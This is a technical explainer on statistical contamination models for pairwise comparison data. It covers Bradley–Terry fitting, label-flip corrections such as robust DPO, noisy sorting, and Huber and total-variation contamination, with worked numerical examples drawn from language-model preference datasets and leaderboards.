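# Contamination models for corrupted pairwise comparison data

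## What does a set of pairwise comparisons contain, and which parts can be corrupted?

A pairwise comparison is a judgement about which of two things is better, stronger or preferred. Statisticians have used such judgements to rate chess players, wines, journals and universities, and AI developers now use them to rank and train language models. Analysts usually collect many comparisons and fit one score to each item. Some comparisons may be wrong because a person clicked the wrong button, a seller paid for fake votes, or a hired annotator did not read the answers. A contamination model is a set of assumptions about which parts of the data can be wrong, how they can be wrong, how much of the data can be wrong, and what the corrupting party knows.

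### Records and the comparison graph

A record is one stored comparison, containing at least the pair and the outcome. LMArena (2025), a website where visitors vote between the answers of two language models, released about 140,000 records that also include the full conversation, the vote's place within its session, and a winner field that also allows a tie or a verdict that both answers were bad. An earlier release by LMSYS, from when the site was called Chatbot Arena, included an anonymized ID for each voter and a timestamp. Datasets for training language models usually contain much less. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the typical entry as a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. If a dataset omits the annotator (the person or model that gave the outcome), nobody can check whether the errors came from a few people.

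A comparison graph has a dot for every item and a line between any two items that someone compared. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, label each line with the number of comparisons, m_ij, and write Y_ij for the number of times item i beat item j. If the graph splits into two unconnected pieces, an item in one can't be ranked against an item in the other, however much data each piece contains. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, gives the example of two studies of beverages, which an analyst can combine only if at least one drink appears in both.

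### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard account of how clean outcomes arise is the Bradley–Terry model. Each item i has a positive weight w_i, and item i beats item j with probability

w_i / (w_i + w_j).

Ernst Zermelo devised the model for chess in the 1920s, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). The second form of the model replaces each weight with its logarithm, the score θ_i = log w_i. The same probability is then σ(θ_i − θ_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any difference in score into a number between 0 and 1.

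The probabilities depend only on ratios of weights, or differences of scores. Multiplying every weight by ten, or adding the same constant to every score, leaves them unchanged, so the analyst has to fix the scale or the shift by convention. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists the two common conventions: make the scores sum to zero, or set one chosen item's score to zero. LMArena used a version of the second in the analysis that accompanied its release, fixing one model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 and measuring the rest relative to it. The choice of convention does not affect which item is better. Because only differences matter, the scores also cannot show whether a person likes an item. Cattelan points out that two people can give identical preferences while one likes every item and the other dislikes them all.

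In this example, three items, A, B and C, have weights 4, 2 and 1. Their scores are 1.39, 0.69 and 0, with C as the reference item. The last column below is based on 150 comparisons of each pair, or 450 records in all.

| Pair | Odds for the first item | Probability that it wins | Difference in score | Expected wins out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2 to 1 | 2/3 | 0.69 | 100 |
| B against C | 2 to 1 | 2/3 | 0.69 | 100 |
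| A against C | 4 to 1 | 4/5 | 1.39 | 120 |

The odds multiply (2 × 2 = 4), and they would do so whatever numbers were chosen. I. J. Good showed in 1955 that requiring this for every three items leads to the Bradley–Terry model, a derivation that Hamilton and colleagues reproduce. The rule makes part of the data redundant, and most methods for dealing with corrupted pairs rely on that redundancy. Three items have three pairwise probabilities but only two free differences in score, which leaves one check. Ten items with every pair compared have 45 probabilities and nine free differences, which leaves 36 checks.

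A failed check does not prove corruption. Honest preferences can be circular, like the outcomes in Rock–Paper–Scissors, and then no set of scores reproduces them. Fang and colleagues treat this as a limitation of the model. Contamination models mostly assume that the clean data follow Bradley–Terry, so every departure counts as corruption.

### Fitting the scores

Analysts usually estimate the scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores under which the recorded outcomes would have been most probable. In the notation above, they maximize the sum over all pairs of

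Y_ij log σ(θ_i − θ_j) + (m_ij − Y_ij) log σ(θ_j − θ_i).

Setting the derivative to zero requires the fitted model to predict the same number of wins for each item as the data contain. With the expected outcomes in the table, A has 220 wins, B has 150 and C has 80, and the fit returns weights in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. For a given number of comparisons between each pair, the fit depends only on these totals, so a false win counts exactly as much as a true one. A finite solution also requires that, for every split of the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other (Ford, 1957). If A never lost, its fitted score would grow without bound.

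A reward model is a neural network that assigns a score to a response given its prompt. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how developers fit one by the same principle. The network's output r(prompt, response) replaces θ, and training lowers the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). The free shift can now differ between prompts, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes a proof that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. A reward of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another therefore does not by itself mean the first response is better.

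### Sampling noise is not contamination

In the example, C beats A one time in five. The model allows for such upsets, so a record in which C won is not a sign of an error, and neither is disagreement between two careful annotators. Over 150 comparisons, A should win about 120, with a standard deviation of about 5, or 3.3 percentage points in its share of wins. Over 15,000 comparisons, the standard deviation of that share falls to a third of a point. Han and colleagues note that for a fixed set of items and a connected graph, the maximum likelihood scores converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons on every line of the graph grows.

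Now suppose someone changes 45 of the 450 records from "A beat B" to "B beat A". B then leads that pair by 95 to 55. The win totals become 175, 195 and 80, and the fitted weights move from 4 : 2 : 1 to roughly 2.5 : 3 : 1, which puts B first. Collecting a hundred times as much data, with a tenth of it altered in the same way, would only make the fit more likely to produce the wrong order.

Dependence between records is an intermediate case. The likelihood above treats records as independent, but Cattelan warns that several answers from one person probably are not. When describing its data, LMArena mostly counted only the first vote of each session so that no session had too much weight, but its leaderboard used all the votes. Dependence makes the scores less certain than they would be with the same number of independent records, but it doesn't necessarily bias them. Adding annotators fixes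 this, but collecting more answers from the same annotators may not.

### The four choices that define a contamination model

In the literature, whoever or whatever corrupts the data is called an adversary, even if the corruption is accidental. The term signals that the guarantee should hold for the worst corruption the assumptions allow. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, sort adversaries by the share of the sample they control, by whether they can add points, remove them or do both, and by whether they see the clean points first. A model for pairwise data must also specify what counts as a point, which is not obvious.

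A contamination model must specify the unit of corruption. The smallest unit is the outcome, where the pair is unchanged and only the recorded winner may be wrong. If the unit is the whole record, the adversary can also invent comparisons that nobody made, and so change which pairs appear and how often. Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions*, take the pair as the unit. Each edge of the comparison graph has one number, the share of wins, which is either uncorrupted or arbitrary. Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022), in *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, take the annotator as the unit. They object that pairs are unlikely in practice to divide into wholly compromised and wholly clean ones, since both good and bad annotators can judge the same pair. This objection is persuasive for a crowd of hired annotators,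 but less so where a software fault or a seller's campaign affects particular pairs.

Contamination models also differ in the changes they allow. A mild model permits only reversals of the outcome, perhaps at random, while a severe one permits any change. Deletion can distort the data without leaving any false records. If someone removes 45 of A's 120 wins over C and leaves C's 30 wins, A's odds fall from 4:1 to 2.5:1. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) formalizes this as subtractive contamination, in which no observation's probability may grow by more than a factor of 1 + ε.

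The contamination rate ε is the share of the data that may be corrupted, and it sets the adversary's budget. Its meaning depends on what it is a share of and whether the adversary can concentrate the corruption. The 45 altered records above were a tenth of the whole but three tenths of the records on A and B, which is why they could reverse that pair. Rates for different units also do not convert into one another. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces a preference dataset with 3,603 annotators, who made a median of 67 comparisons each. One bad annotator at the median is less than 0.03% of the annotators but contributes 67 records, which can all be corrupted in the same direction.

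The remaining choice is what the adversary knows. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) defines an oblivious adversary as one that must fix its corruption before the sample is drawn, and an adaptive adversary as one that sees the sample before choosing what to alter. The adversary in Peter Huber's founding model from the 1960s is weaker than a general oblivious one because its bad points are independent draws from one distribution. At the other extreme, the adversary in Datar and colleagues' model knows the true weights, the comparison graph, the honest votes and the ranking algorithm, and can coordinate all the bad annotators.

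### Measuring the distance between clean and corrupted data

Several models express the budget as a total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For a finite list of outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each outcome.

Suppose A beats C with probability 0.8 in a clean comparison, and the corrupted data show 0.7. The distance between the two distributions is ½(|0.8 − 0.7| + |0.2 − 0.3|) = 0.1, which means one has to change at least a tenth of the outcomes to turn the first distribution into the second. The same measure applies to whole records. When the three pairs are equally common, lowering A's wins against B from 100 in 150 to 55 in 150 gives a distance of 0.3 on that pair and 0.1 over the dataset, which matches the 45 altered records in 450.

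### What a guarantee can promise

Results about contaminated comparisons differ in what they guarantee once sampling noise is gone. The strongest guarantee is exact recovery in the limit, which means that the estimated weights converge to the true weights as the number of comparisons per pair grows, despite the corruption. Agarwal and colleagues prove results of this type. In their model, the data on uncorrupted pairs become exact in the limit, and if there are enough of these pairs in the right places, the redundancy in the odds identifies the true weights.

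When corruption can slightly affect every pair, the best available result is usually an error bounded by some function of ε. Diakonikolas and Kane explain why the error cannot in general fall to zero: an adversary can add different noise to two slightly different clean distributions and make the resulting mixtures identical. For example, suppose A wins 80% of its comparisons with C in unlimited data, and the clean distribution for this pair is within total variation distance 0.1 of the observed one. A's true probability of winning could then be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, which means odds from 7 to 3 up to 9 to 1. A ranks above C throughout that range, but at a distance of 0.3 the range would reach one half, and the order would also be in doubt.

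Sometimes there is no guarantee because the scores are not identifiable. Fang and colleagues call a Bradley–Terry model identifiable if two different sets of scores, once the shift is fixed, can never produce the same distribution of outcomes. Contamination makes this harder to satisfy, since two different sets of scores may produce the same data when each has its own corruption. With three items, arbitrary corruption of even one pair makes the scores unidentifiable. For example, odds of 2 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 1 for A over C are inconsistent, but changing any one of them restores consistency. The weights of A, B and C become 4 : 2 : 1 if the A–C odds are changed, 1 : 2 : 1 if the A–B odds are, and 2 : 1 : 2 if the B–C odds are.

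Datar and colleagues prove that once an adversary controls at least half of the annotators, no algorithm can accurately recover the weights with probability above one half for every possible set of weights. For example, half of the annotators might answer honestly from weights 4, 2 and 1, while the other half answer as if the weights were 1, 2 and 4. In the pooled answers, each item in a pair is then equally likely to win. If the dataset recorded which annotator gave each answer, one could separate the two groups but not tell which was honest. If all annotators shared a bias, there would be no second group to find.

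## What happens when outcomes are flipped at random?

The mildest contamination model is the random flip, in which some recorded outcomes are reversed at random, with a probability that doesn't depend on which item won. An annotator who occasionally clicks the wrong button makes this kind of error. Random flips weaken every preference in the data without reversing any, and an analyst who knows the flip rate can correct for their average effect. Analysts rarely know the rate, however. If it depends on which item won, the flips can also reverse preferences.

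### One flip rate for all comparisons

Suppose item i beats item j with probability p, and each record then flips with probability ε. The data show a win for i if i won and the record stayed as it was, or if i lost and the record flipped. The observed probability is therefore

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε.

Subtracting one half from each side gives p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), so flips multiply each preference's distance from one half by 1 − 2ε. When ε is below one half, this factor is positive and the favourite in each pair stays the same. When ε = ½, every observed outcome has probability one half, so no amount of data can recover the original preferences.

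With the weights 4, 2 and 1 and a flip rate of 0.1, the three pairs change as follows.

| Pair | Clean probability | Observed probability | Clean odds | Observed odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.667 | 0.633 | 2 | 1.73 |
| B against C | 0.667 | 0.633 | 2 | 1.73 |
| A against C | 0.800 | 0.740 | 4 | 2.85 |

After random flips, the observed odds no longer multiply exactly as the Bradley–Terry model requires. The square of 1.73 is 2.98, but the odds for A over C are 2.85. This discrepancy is so small that an analyst would need about 25,000 comparisons of each pair before it reached two standard errors.

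An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to these data gives weights of about 2.9 : 1.7 : 1. The order is right, but the gaps are too small. This may not matter to someone who wants only a ranking, but it should matter to a developer who uses the scores as rewards, because training balances the size of a reward difference against a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

### Correcting the loss when the rate is known

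For one record, let L be the usual loss, −log σ(recorded winner's score − recorded loser's score), and let L_rev be the loss for the opposite outcome. The aim is to find a combination aL + bL_rev whose average over the flips equals the loss on the true outcome. Call the loss on the true outcome T and the loss on its reverse T_rev. With probability 1 − ε the record is true, so L = T and L_rev = T_rev. With probability ε the two swap places. The average is

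[(1 − ε)a + εb] T + [(1 − ε)b + εa] T_rev.

Setting the first bracket to 1 and the second to 0 gives a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and b = −ε/(1 − 2ε). The corrected loss is then

[(1 − ε)L − εL_rev] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the clean loss for every set of scores, so it is an unbiased estimate. At ε = 0.1, each record counts 1.125 times and its opposite counts −0.125 times. After flips, A has 95 expected wins and 55 expected losses against B in 150 comparisons, and 1.125 × 95 − 0.125 × 55 = 100, the clean figure. The same calculation corrects A's expected wins over C from 111 to 120, and the fit gives the ratio 4 : 2 : 1 for A, B and C.

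Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied this correction to language model training. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It scores a response by dividing the response's probability under the model being trained by its probability under a fixed reference model, then multiplying the logarithm of that ratio by a constant β. Robust DPO uses these scores in the corrected loss, and the same correction works for reward models.

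There are two other ways to build a known flip rate into the loss. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses (1 − ε)L + εL_rev, with a plus sign where the corrected loss has a minus. The other option is the exact likelihood of the flipped data, −log[(1 − ε)σ(x) + εσ(−x)], where x is the recorded winner's lead in score. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that the conservative loss is an upper bound on this likelihood loss. With unlimited data on A against C, the losses lead to different answers:

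| Loss | Fitted probability that A beats C |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.74 |
| Conservative | 0.69 |
| Corrected (robust DPO) | 0.80 |
| Exact likelihood | 0.80 |

The conservative loss shrinks the preference a second time instead of correcting for the flips. It may still help with limited data, because it discourages a flexible model from fitting very large score differences to individual records.

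Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Human Preferences Flip* that the exact likelihood has its minimum in the right place if the flip rate is correct. Chowdhury and colleagues object to this likelihood because its average differs from the clean loss. The values do differ, but fitting depends on where the minimum lies.

The exact likelihood also has the practical advantage that its loss cannot fall below −log(1 − ε). The corrected loss equals L − εx/(1 − 2ε), which keeps falling as x grows. If each pair of responses appears only once, as in much language-model data, a flexible model can lower the corrected loss without limit by widening every gap. The theory for robust DPO rules this out by bounding the model's parameters, which the exact likelihood does not require.

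### What the flips cost

Dividing by 1 − 2ε undoes the shrinkage but magnifies sampling noise. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound that grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), so reaching the same accuracy as with unflipped data takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 0.1 and 25 times at 0.4.

They also bound the gap in expected reward between the trained model and the best one, for models whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features, up to a normalizing constant. If the sampled responses vary enough in every feature direction, the gap shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), where n is the number of comparisons. Without that condition, their bound contains a term that shrinks only as n^(−1/4). Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, obtain n^(−1/2) in the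 general case, for the same algorithm and the same flips. Halving an error of order n^(−1/4) takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four times for an error of order n^(−1/2).

Zhou and colleagues reach this result through privacy. They show that random flips at a known rate are equivalent to randomised response, a survey technique from 1965. A respondent answers a sensitive question truthfully with a fixed probability and otherwise gives the opposite answer, so that no single answer proves anything about the person. A flip rate of 0.1 makes the true answer nine times as likely as the false one. The survey analyst then shifts and scales each answer to remove the bias, and in the example this gives the same 1.125 and −0.125 as before. Zhou and colleagues add that the factor 1/(1 − 2ε) matches a known lower bound, so a cleverer method could not avoid it. (Under arbitrary corruption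 the same algorithm has an error that never vanishes, and the order of privacy and corruption starts to matter.)

### When the flip rate is a guess

A survey designer knows the flip rate because they chose it, but an analyst doesn't know how often annotators make mistakes. Suppose the true rate in the example is 0.1 and the analyst applies the correction with a different value.

| Assumed flip rate | Corrected share of A's wins over C | Fitted weights, A : B : C |
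|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 2.9 : 1.7 : 1 |
| 0.1 (the true rate) | 0.80 | 4 : 2 : 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 7.8 : 2.8 : 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 227 : 15 : 1 |

The items stay in the same order whichever flip rate is guessed, but the sizes of the score differences change. Guessing 0.2 distorts the difference between A and C about twice as much as ignoring the flips, so an analyst who is unsure should probably guess low. The share of 1.10 in the last row is impossible, which shows that the assumed flip rate of 0.3 is too high. At that rate, no item could appear to win more than 70% of the time, but A appears to win 74%. The most lopsided pair in a large dataset therefore sets an upper limit on the flip rate.

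Chowdhury and colleagues treat the flip rate ε as known in their proofs and tune it in practice. In one experiment they trained a small language model, GPT-2 large, to write positive film reviews, and deliberately flipped 40% of the preferences. After 1,000 steps the mean reward was 0.99 with robust DPO, 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with conservative DPO. The true flip rate in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue was unknown, so they tried values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for ε and kept 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on held-out comparisons. With a larger model, Llama-2-7b, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for conservative DPO.

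Accuracy is weak evidence about the flip rate, though. It depends only on which response scores higher, and with plenty of data and a flexible model, that response is the same for every assumed rate below one half. The assumed rate with the best accuracy may be the one that makes training most stable. The gain on the dialogue data is evidence that the method helped there, but not that a tenth of the labels were wrong.

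Estimating the flip rate from the data requires an assumption about the clean preferences. In the three-item example, the Bradley–Terry model requires the odds to multiply, and 0.1 is the only rate below one half for which the corrected odds do so. But detecting the flips this way means distinguishing odds of 2.98 from 2.85, which takes tens of thousands of comparisons. Even unlimited data cannot distinguish a rate of 0.1 with weights 4 : 2 : 1 from a rate of 0.9 with weights 1 : 2 : 4.

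*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) describes a more careful way to estimate the flip rate. The researchers fit the reward on four fifths of the comparisons, freeze it, and estimate the flip rate on the rest. Using the same comparisons for both steps understates the rate, because the fitted model has partly learned the errors. They also re-estimate the scale of the scores along with the flip rate. A small scale and a high flip rate both pull probabilities towards one half, so it is easy to mistake one for the other.

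### Finding the individual flips

Flipped records are hard to find and then delete or reverse, because they look the same as genuine upsets. In the example, C appears to beat A in 26% of their comparisons. Genuine upsets account for 18 of those percentage points and flips for 8, so deleting every upset would remove more than two correct records for each flipped one.

Luo and colleagues prove that this difficulty is fundamental when each comparison has a single annotation. If a record is as likely to have been flipped as not, even an analyst who knows the true scores will guess wrong about whether it was flipped with probability at least 1/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the true difference in score. This probability is one fifth for A against C and one third for A against B. Identifying every flip among n records requires score differences of order log n. With 10,000 records, that means odds of roughly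 10,000 to 1 on every pair, which would rule out most comparisons worth asking a person about. The corrected loss avoids the problem because it works as long as the flips average out.

### Flip rates that differ between pairs

A single flip rate is hard to defend for human annotators, who presumably make more mistakes on long or confusing responses. Bounded flips, also called Massart noise, allow each pair its own rate, as long as every rate is below one half by some fixed margin. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2020) states the condition for comparisons: every answer is correct with probability at least ½ + λ. Equivalently, an adversary may flip each answer with any probability it chooses, up to ½ − λ.

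In some models, a clean answer always names the better item. Under Bradley–Terry, the weaker item sometimes wins even without a flip. If p is the clean probability that one item beats the other and p′ is the probability after flips, then p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε_ij)(p − ½), where ε_ij is the flip rate for that pair. As long as ε_ij is below ½, the stronger item is still more likely to win, but the observed probabilities no longer determine the Bradley–Terry weights. If A appears to beat C 56% of the time and the flip rate could be anything up to 0.4, the clean probability could be anything from 0.56 to 0.80.

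Bounded flips can make a Bradley–Terry fit produce the wrong order. Suppose 40% of the records involving A flip, perhaps because A's answers are long, and no records comparing B with C do. In 150 comparisons of each pair, A then has 80 expected wins over B and 84 over C, while B still has 100 over C. A has a majority against both rivals, but its total is 164 wins and B's is 170. With equal numbers of comparisons, the fit ranks items by total wins. The fitted weights are roughly 1.5 : 1.6 : 1, which puts B first, and collecting more data would not correct the order.

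One remedy is to model the flip rate. Xu and colleagues replace the constant ε in the exact likelihood with a rate ε_x that depends on the prompt and the two responses:

−log[(1 − ε_x)p + ε_x(1 − p)].

The flip model is a logistic regression that calculates the flip rate ε_x from the lengths of the responses, their improbability under the language model, and their current implicit rewards. Training alternates between the flip model and the language model. A comparison with ε_x = 0.5 has no influence on the language model, and one with a higher ε_x updates it as if the label had been reversed.

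Allowing flip rates above one half goes beyond bounded flips and creates an ambiguity. An observed probability of 0.56 fits a true probability of 0.8 with a flip rate of 0.4 and a true probability of 0.2 with a flip rate of 0.6 equally well. Xu and colleagues prove that the language model converges to the right answer if the flip rates are correct, and that the flip model converges if the preference probabilities are correct. Each proof assumes the other's conclusion. In practice, the method relies on neural networks tending to learn general patterns before they memorize errors, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

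Xu and colleagues calculated a flip score for each pair from features like those above and reversed the pairs that scored over 0.8. When this reversed 40% of the UltraFeedback dataset, a one-billion-parameter model trained with their method chose the better response in 71% of clean test pairs. Ordinary DPO reached 52% and robust DPO 48%, slightly worse than guessing. These results are encouraging, but the flips came from the same family of models that the method fits. That gives it an advantage, although the experiment also handicapped it by limiting it to the length features. At the least, the result shows that a uniform correction can fail badly when the errors concentrate on particular pairs.

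### Sorting with bounded flips

If the weights cannot be recovered but the better item in every pair is still more likely to be recorded as the winner, the natural goal is to recover only the order. Braverman and Mossel (2007) developed the basic theory in *Noisy sorting without resampling*. In their model, n items have a true order, and each pair can be compared only once. Each comparison is independently correct with probability at least ½ + γ. They look for the order that contradicts the fewest recorded outcomes. In the example above, where the Bradley–Terry fit put B first, this rule gives the correct order, because A > B > C contradicts 186 records and B > A > C contradicts 196.

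The true order cannot be recovered exactly when n is large, because only one unreliable direct comparison separates each item from its neighbour. But the order that contradicts the fewest comparisons is close to it. With high probability, the items' displacements from their true positions add up to at most a constant times n, and no item is displaced by more than a constant times log n. In a list of a million items, most would be only a few places off if γ is not too small.

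A candidate order that disagrees with the true order on k pairs can fit the data as well as the true order only if at least half of those k comparisons came out wrong, which happens with probability at most e^(−2kγ²). The number of candidate orders within a given total displacement of the true order grows slowly enough that probably no order displaced by more than some multiple of n fits as well. A further argument shows that one badly misplaced item would require many others nearby to be misplaced too, which the bound on total displacement rules out.

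Finding the order with the fewest contradictions is computationally intractable in the worst case. Braverman and Mossel insert the items one at a time and use the fact that no item needs to move far, which gives a running time of n raised to a power of order 1/γ⁴. For γ = 1/6, the value for A against B in the clean example, 1/γ⁴ is 1,296, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

Later work made the theory more practical. Mao, Weed and Rigollet (2017), in *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting*, consider N comparisons of randomly chosen pairs. They prove that the best achievable number of wrongly ordered pairs is of order n³/(Nγ²), capped at order n², even when the error rate varies between pairs. Their algorithm takes roughly n² steps, but its guarantee holds only when all pairs have the same error rate. Penna (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent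 Random Comparison Faults*, reduces the time to order n log n, the same as for sorting without errors, when each comparison is wrong with a fixed probability below one quarter.

Two assumptions limit how well this theory applies to preference data. The first is that the margin γ holds for every pair, yet under Bradley–Terry two items with nearly equal scores beat each other about half the time. Hopkins and colleagues discuss an alternative, the Tsybakov condition, in which the error rate approaches one half as items get closer. The second assumption is that flips are independent across pairs, which fails when an annotator always overrates the same item.

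### Flips that depend on who won

So far a flip has been equally likely whichever item won. Now let a be the probability that a win for the first item flips into a loss, and b the probability that a loss flips into a win. The observed probability becomes

p′ = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

Setting a = b = ε gives the earlier formula. With unequal rates, preferences can reverse even if both rates are well below one half. A beats B with probability 2/3, but if a = 0.4 and b = 0, the observed probability is (2/3) × 0.6 = 0.4, so B appears to be the better item. At these rates, any true preference for the first item weaker than 5/6 reverses. A would therefore also appear to lose to C, because its observed probability of winning would fall from 0.80 to 0.48.

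*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) analyzes what this does to DPO. Training converges to the log-odds of the observed probability, which in the example is log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 instead of log 2 = 0.69. Weighting recorded wins and losses differently can cancel the shift. In the example, each recorded win for A must count three times as much as each recorded loss, because 3 × 0.4 to 0.6 gives the correct odds of 2 to 1.

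Choosing that weight requires knowing a and b, or learning it from some clean comparisons. Qu and colleagues prove that clean data are enough under idealized conditions. Because such data are expensive, their practical method instead translates each prompt into Chinese and back, and favours weights that keep the model's preferences the same on the reworded prompt. This may well suppress random errors, and their experiments with random flips found improvements. It seems less likely to correct a one-sided error, because a model that wrongly prefers B can do so just as consistently after rewording.

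If both rates are known, the correction is p = (p′ − b)/(1 − a − b), provided a + b is less than 1. If they are not, the observed 0.4 could equally come from a true preference for B with no flips. Assuming that each rate is below one half does not remove this ambiguity, although the same assumption was enough to preserve the order when flips did not depend on the winner.

The design of the comparison can sometimes remove asymmetry in the flips. Suppose A truly beats B two-thirds of the time, but annotators turn 40% of wins for the answer shown second into wins for the answer shown first, and never the reverse. A then appears to win 80% of the time when shown first and 40% when shown second. If a coin toss decides the order, A appears to win 60% of the time on average, the same as under a symmetric flip rate of 0.2, so A is still ahead. This works because the experimenter can assign position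 at random. It would not work for flips that favour the longer answer, because the experimenter cannot randomly assign which answer is longer.

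## What if a fraction of the data can be anything at all?

Huber contamination and total-variation contamination limit how much of the data is bad but place no restriction on what the bad data look like. They cover cases such as a seller who buys votes for one product. An analyst can correct for random flips because every record has a known chance of going wrong in a known way, but bought votes don't follow such a pattern. Because the bad data can take any form, some error remains however many comparisons the analyst collects.

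### Huber and total-variation contamination

Under Huber contamination, each record comes from the clean distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary distribution Q with probability ε. The observed distribution R is therefore

R = (1 − ε)P + εQ.

The analyst knows neither Q nor which records came from it. The number of bad records is random. With 450 records and ε = 0.1, it would be about 45, give or take 6. Bateni and Dalalyan (2019), in *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex*, also define a version with a fixed number of bad records. They prove that a method's worst expected error under the random version is at most its worst error when a fixed share 2ε of the records is bad, plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the sample grows.

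R could be a Huber contamination of P exactly when R(x) is at least (1 − ε)P(x) for every kind of record x. If this holds, Q = (R − (1 − ε)P)/ε has no negative entries and sums to 1, so it is a valid distribution. If it fails for any kind of record, too many clean records of that kind have disappeared.

Total-variation contamination allows any R within total variation distance ε of P. This includes every Huber contamination at rate ε, because the distance from R to P is then ε times the distance from Q to P. The reverse is not true. The earlier change of 45 records from "A beat B" to "B beat A" stays within a total variation distance of 0.1, but it cuts the number of "A beat B" records from 100 to 55. Huber contamination at rate 0.1 would leave at least 90, and covering this change requires a rate of 0.45. Deleting 45 of A's 120 wins over C likewise gives a distance of only 0.08 but requires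 a Huber rate of 0.31.

*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes total-variation contamination as equivalent to letting an adversary remove a share ε of the clean distribution and then apply Huber contamination to the rest. In the paper's classification problems, the correct label is a fixed function of the example, so the clean examples that remain still have correct labels. In preference data, however, both outcomes of a comparison are legitimate under Bradley–Terry, so deletion alone can distort the odds.

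Random flips are a special case of Huber contamination. At flip rate ε, the observed probability can be written in two ways:

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + 2ε × ½.

The first form is Huber contamination at rate ε, with a Q that reverses every preference. The second is Huber contamination at rate 2ε, with a Q that makes every outcome a coin toss. At a flip rate of 0.1, both give a probability of 0.74 that A is preferred to C. Outcomes alone therefore can't show whether annotators slipped one time in ten, whether they answered a fifth of the questions by tossing a coin, or whether a tenth of the records came from people who sincerely held the opposite preferences, with weights 1 : 2 : 4.

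### A budget for each pair or for the whole dataset

If the analyst chose which pairs to compare, corruption can change outcomes but not how often each pair appears. Under Huber contamination, Q must then contain each pair as often as P does, so a share ε of every pair's records is bad. The observed probability for any pair lies between (1 − ε)p and (1 − ε)p + ε.

Total-variation contamination limits only the average change. If w_ij is the share of the data that compares i with j, the condition is

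Σ w_ij |p′_ij − p_ij| ≤ ε.

The adversary can choose which comparisons to corrupt within this budget. If a pair makes up 1% of the data and ε is 0.1, the adversary can rewrite every outcome for that pair with at most a tenth of its budget. This may matter a great deal when two groups of items are connected by only a few comparisons, because those comparisons determine how the groups rank against each other. A new item on a leaderboard is also vulnerable, because all of its records together may be a smaller share of the data than ε.

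Huber contamination can also overwhelm a rare pair if the adversary can add comparisons. Suppose comparisons of A and C make up 1% of clean records and Q consists entirely of wins for C over A. At ε = 0.1, the pair grows to 10.9% of the data, and A's win rate against C falls from 80% to about 7%. An analyst who knows how often the pair should appear would notice the increase, which is a good reason to record the sampling plan along with the outcomes.

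### The error that more data cannot remove

Suppose A beats B with probability p = 2/3, and the pair is subject to Huber contamination with ε = 0.1. A's observed win rate is 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 if every bad record is a win for B, and 0.7 if every bad record is a win for A. The observed log-odds can lie between 0.41 and 0.85, while the true value is 0.69. More data would make the estimate of the observed log-odds more precise, but it would not narrow this range.

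The analyst has to infer the clean probability from the observed win rate. If A wins 60% of an unlimited number of comparisons and 10% of the records are bad, the clean probability could be 2/3, with every bad record a win for B, or 5/9, with every bad record a win for A, since 0.9 × 5/9 + 0.1 = 0.6. Any method must give the same answer in both cases because the data are identical. The true log-odds are 0.69 in the first case and 0.22 in the second, so that answer is wrong by at least 0.23 in one of them.

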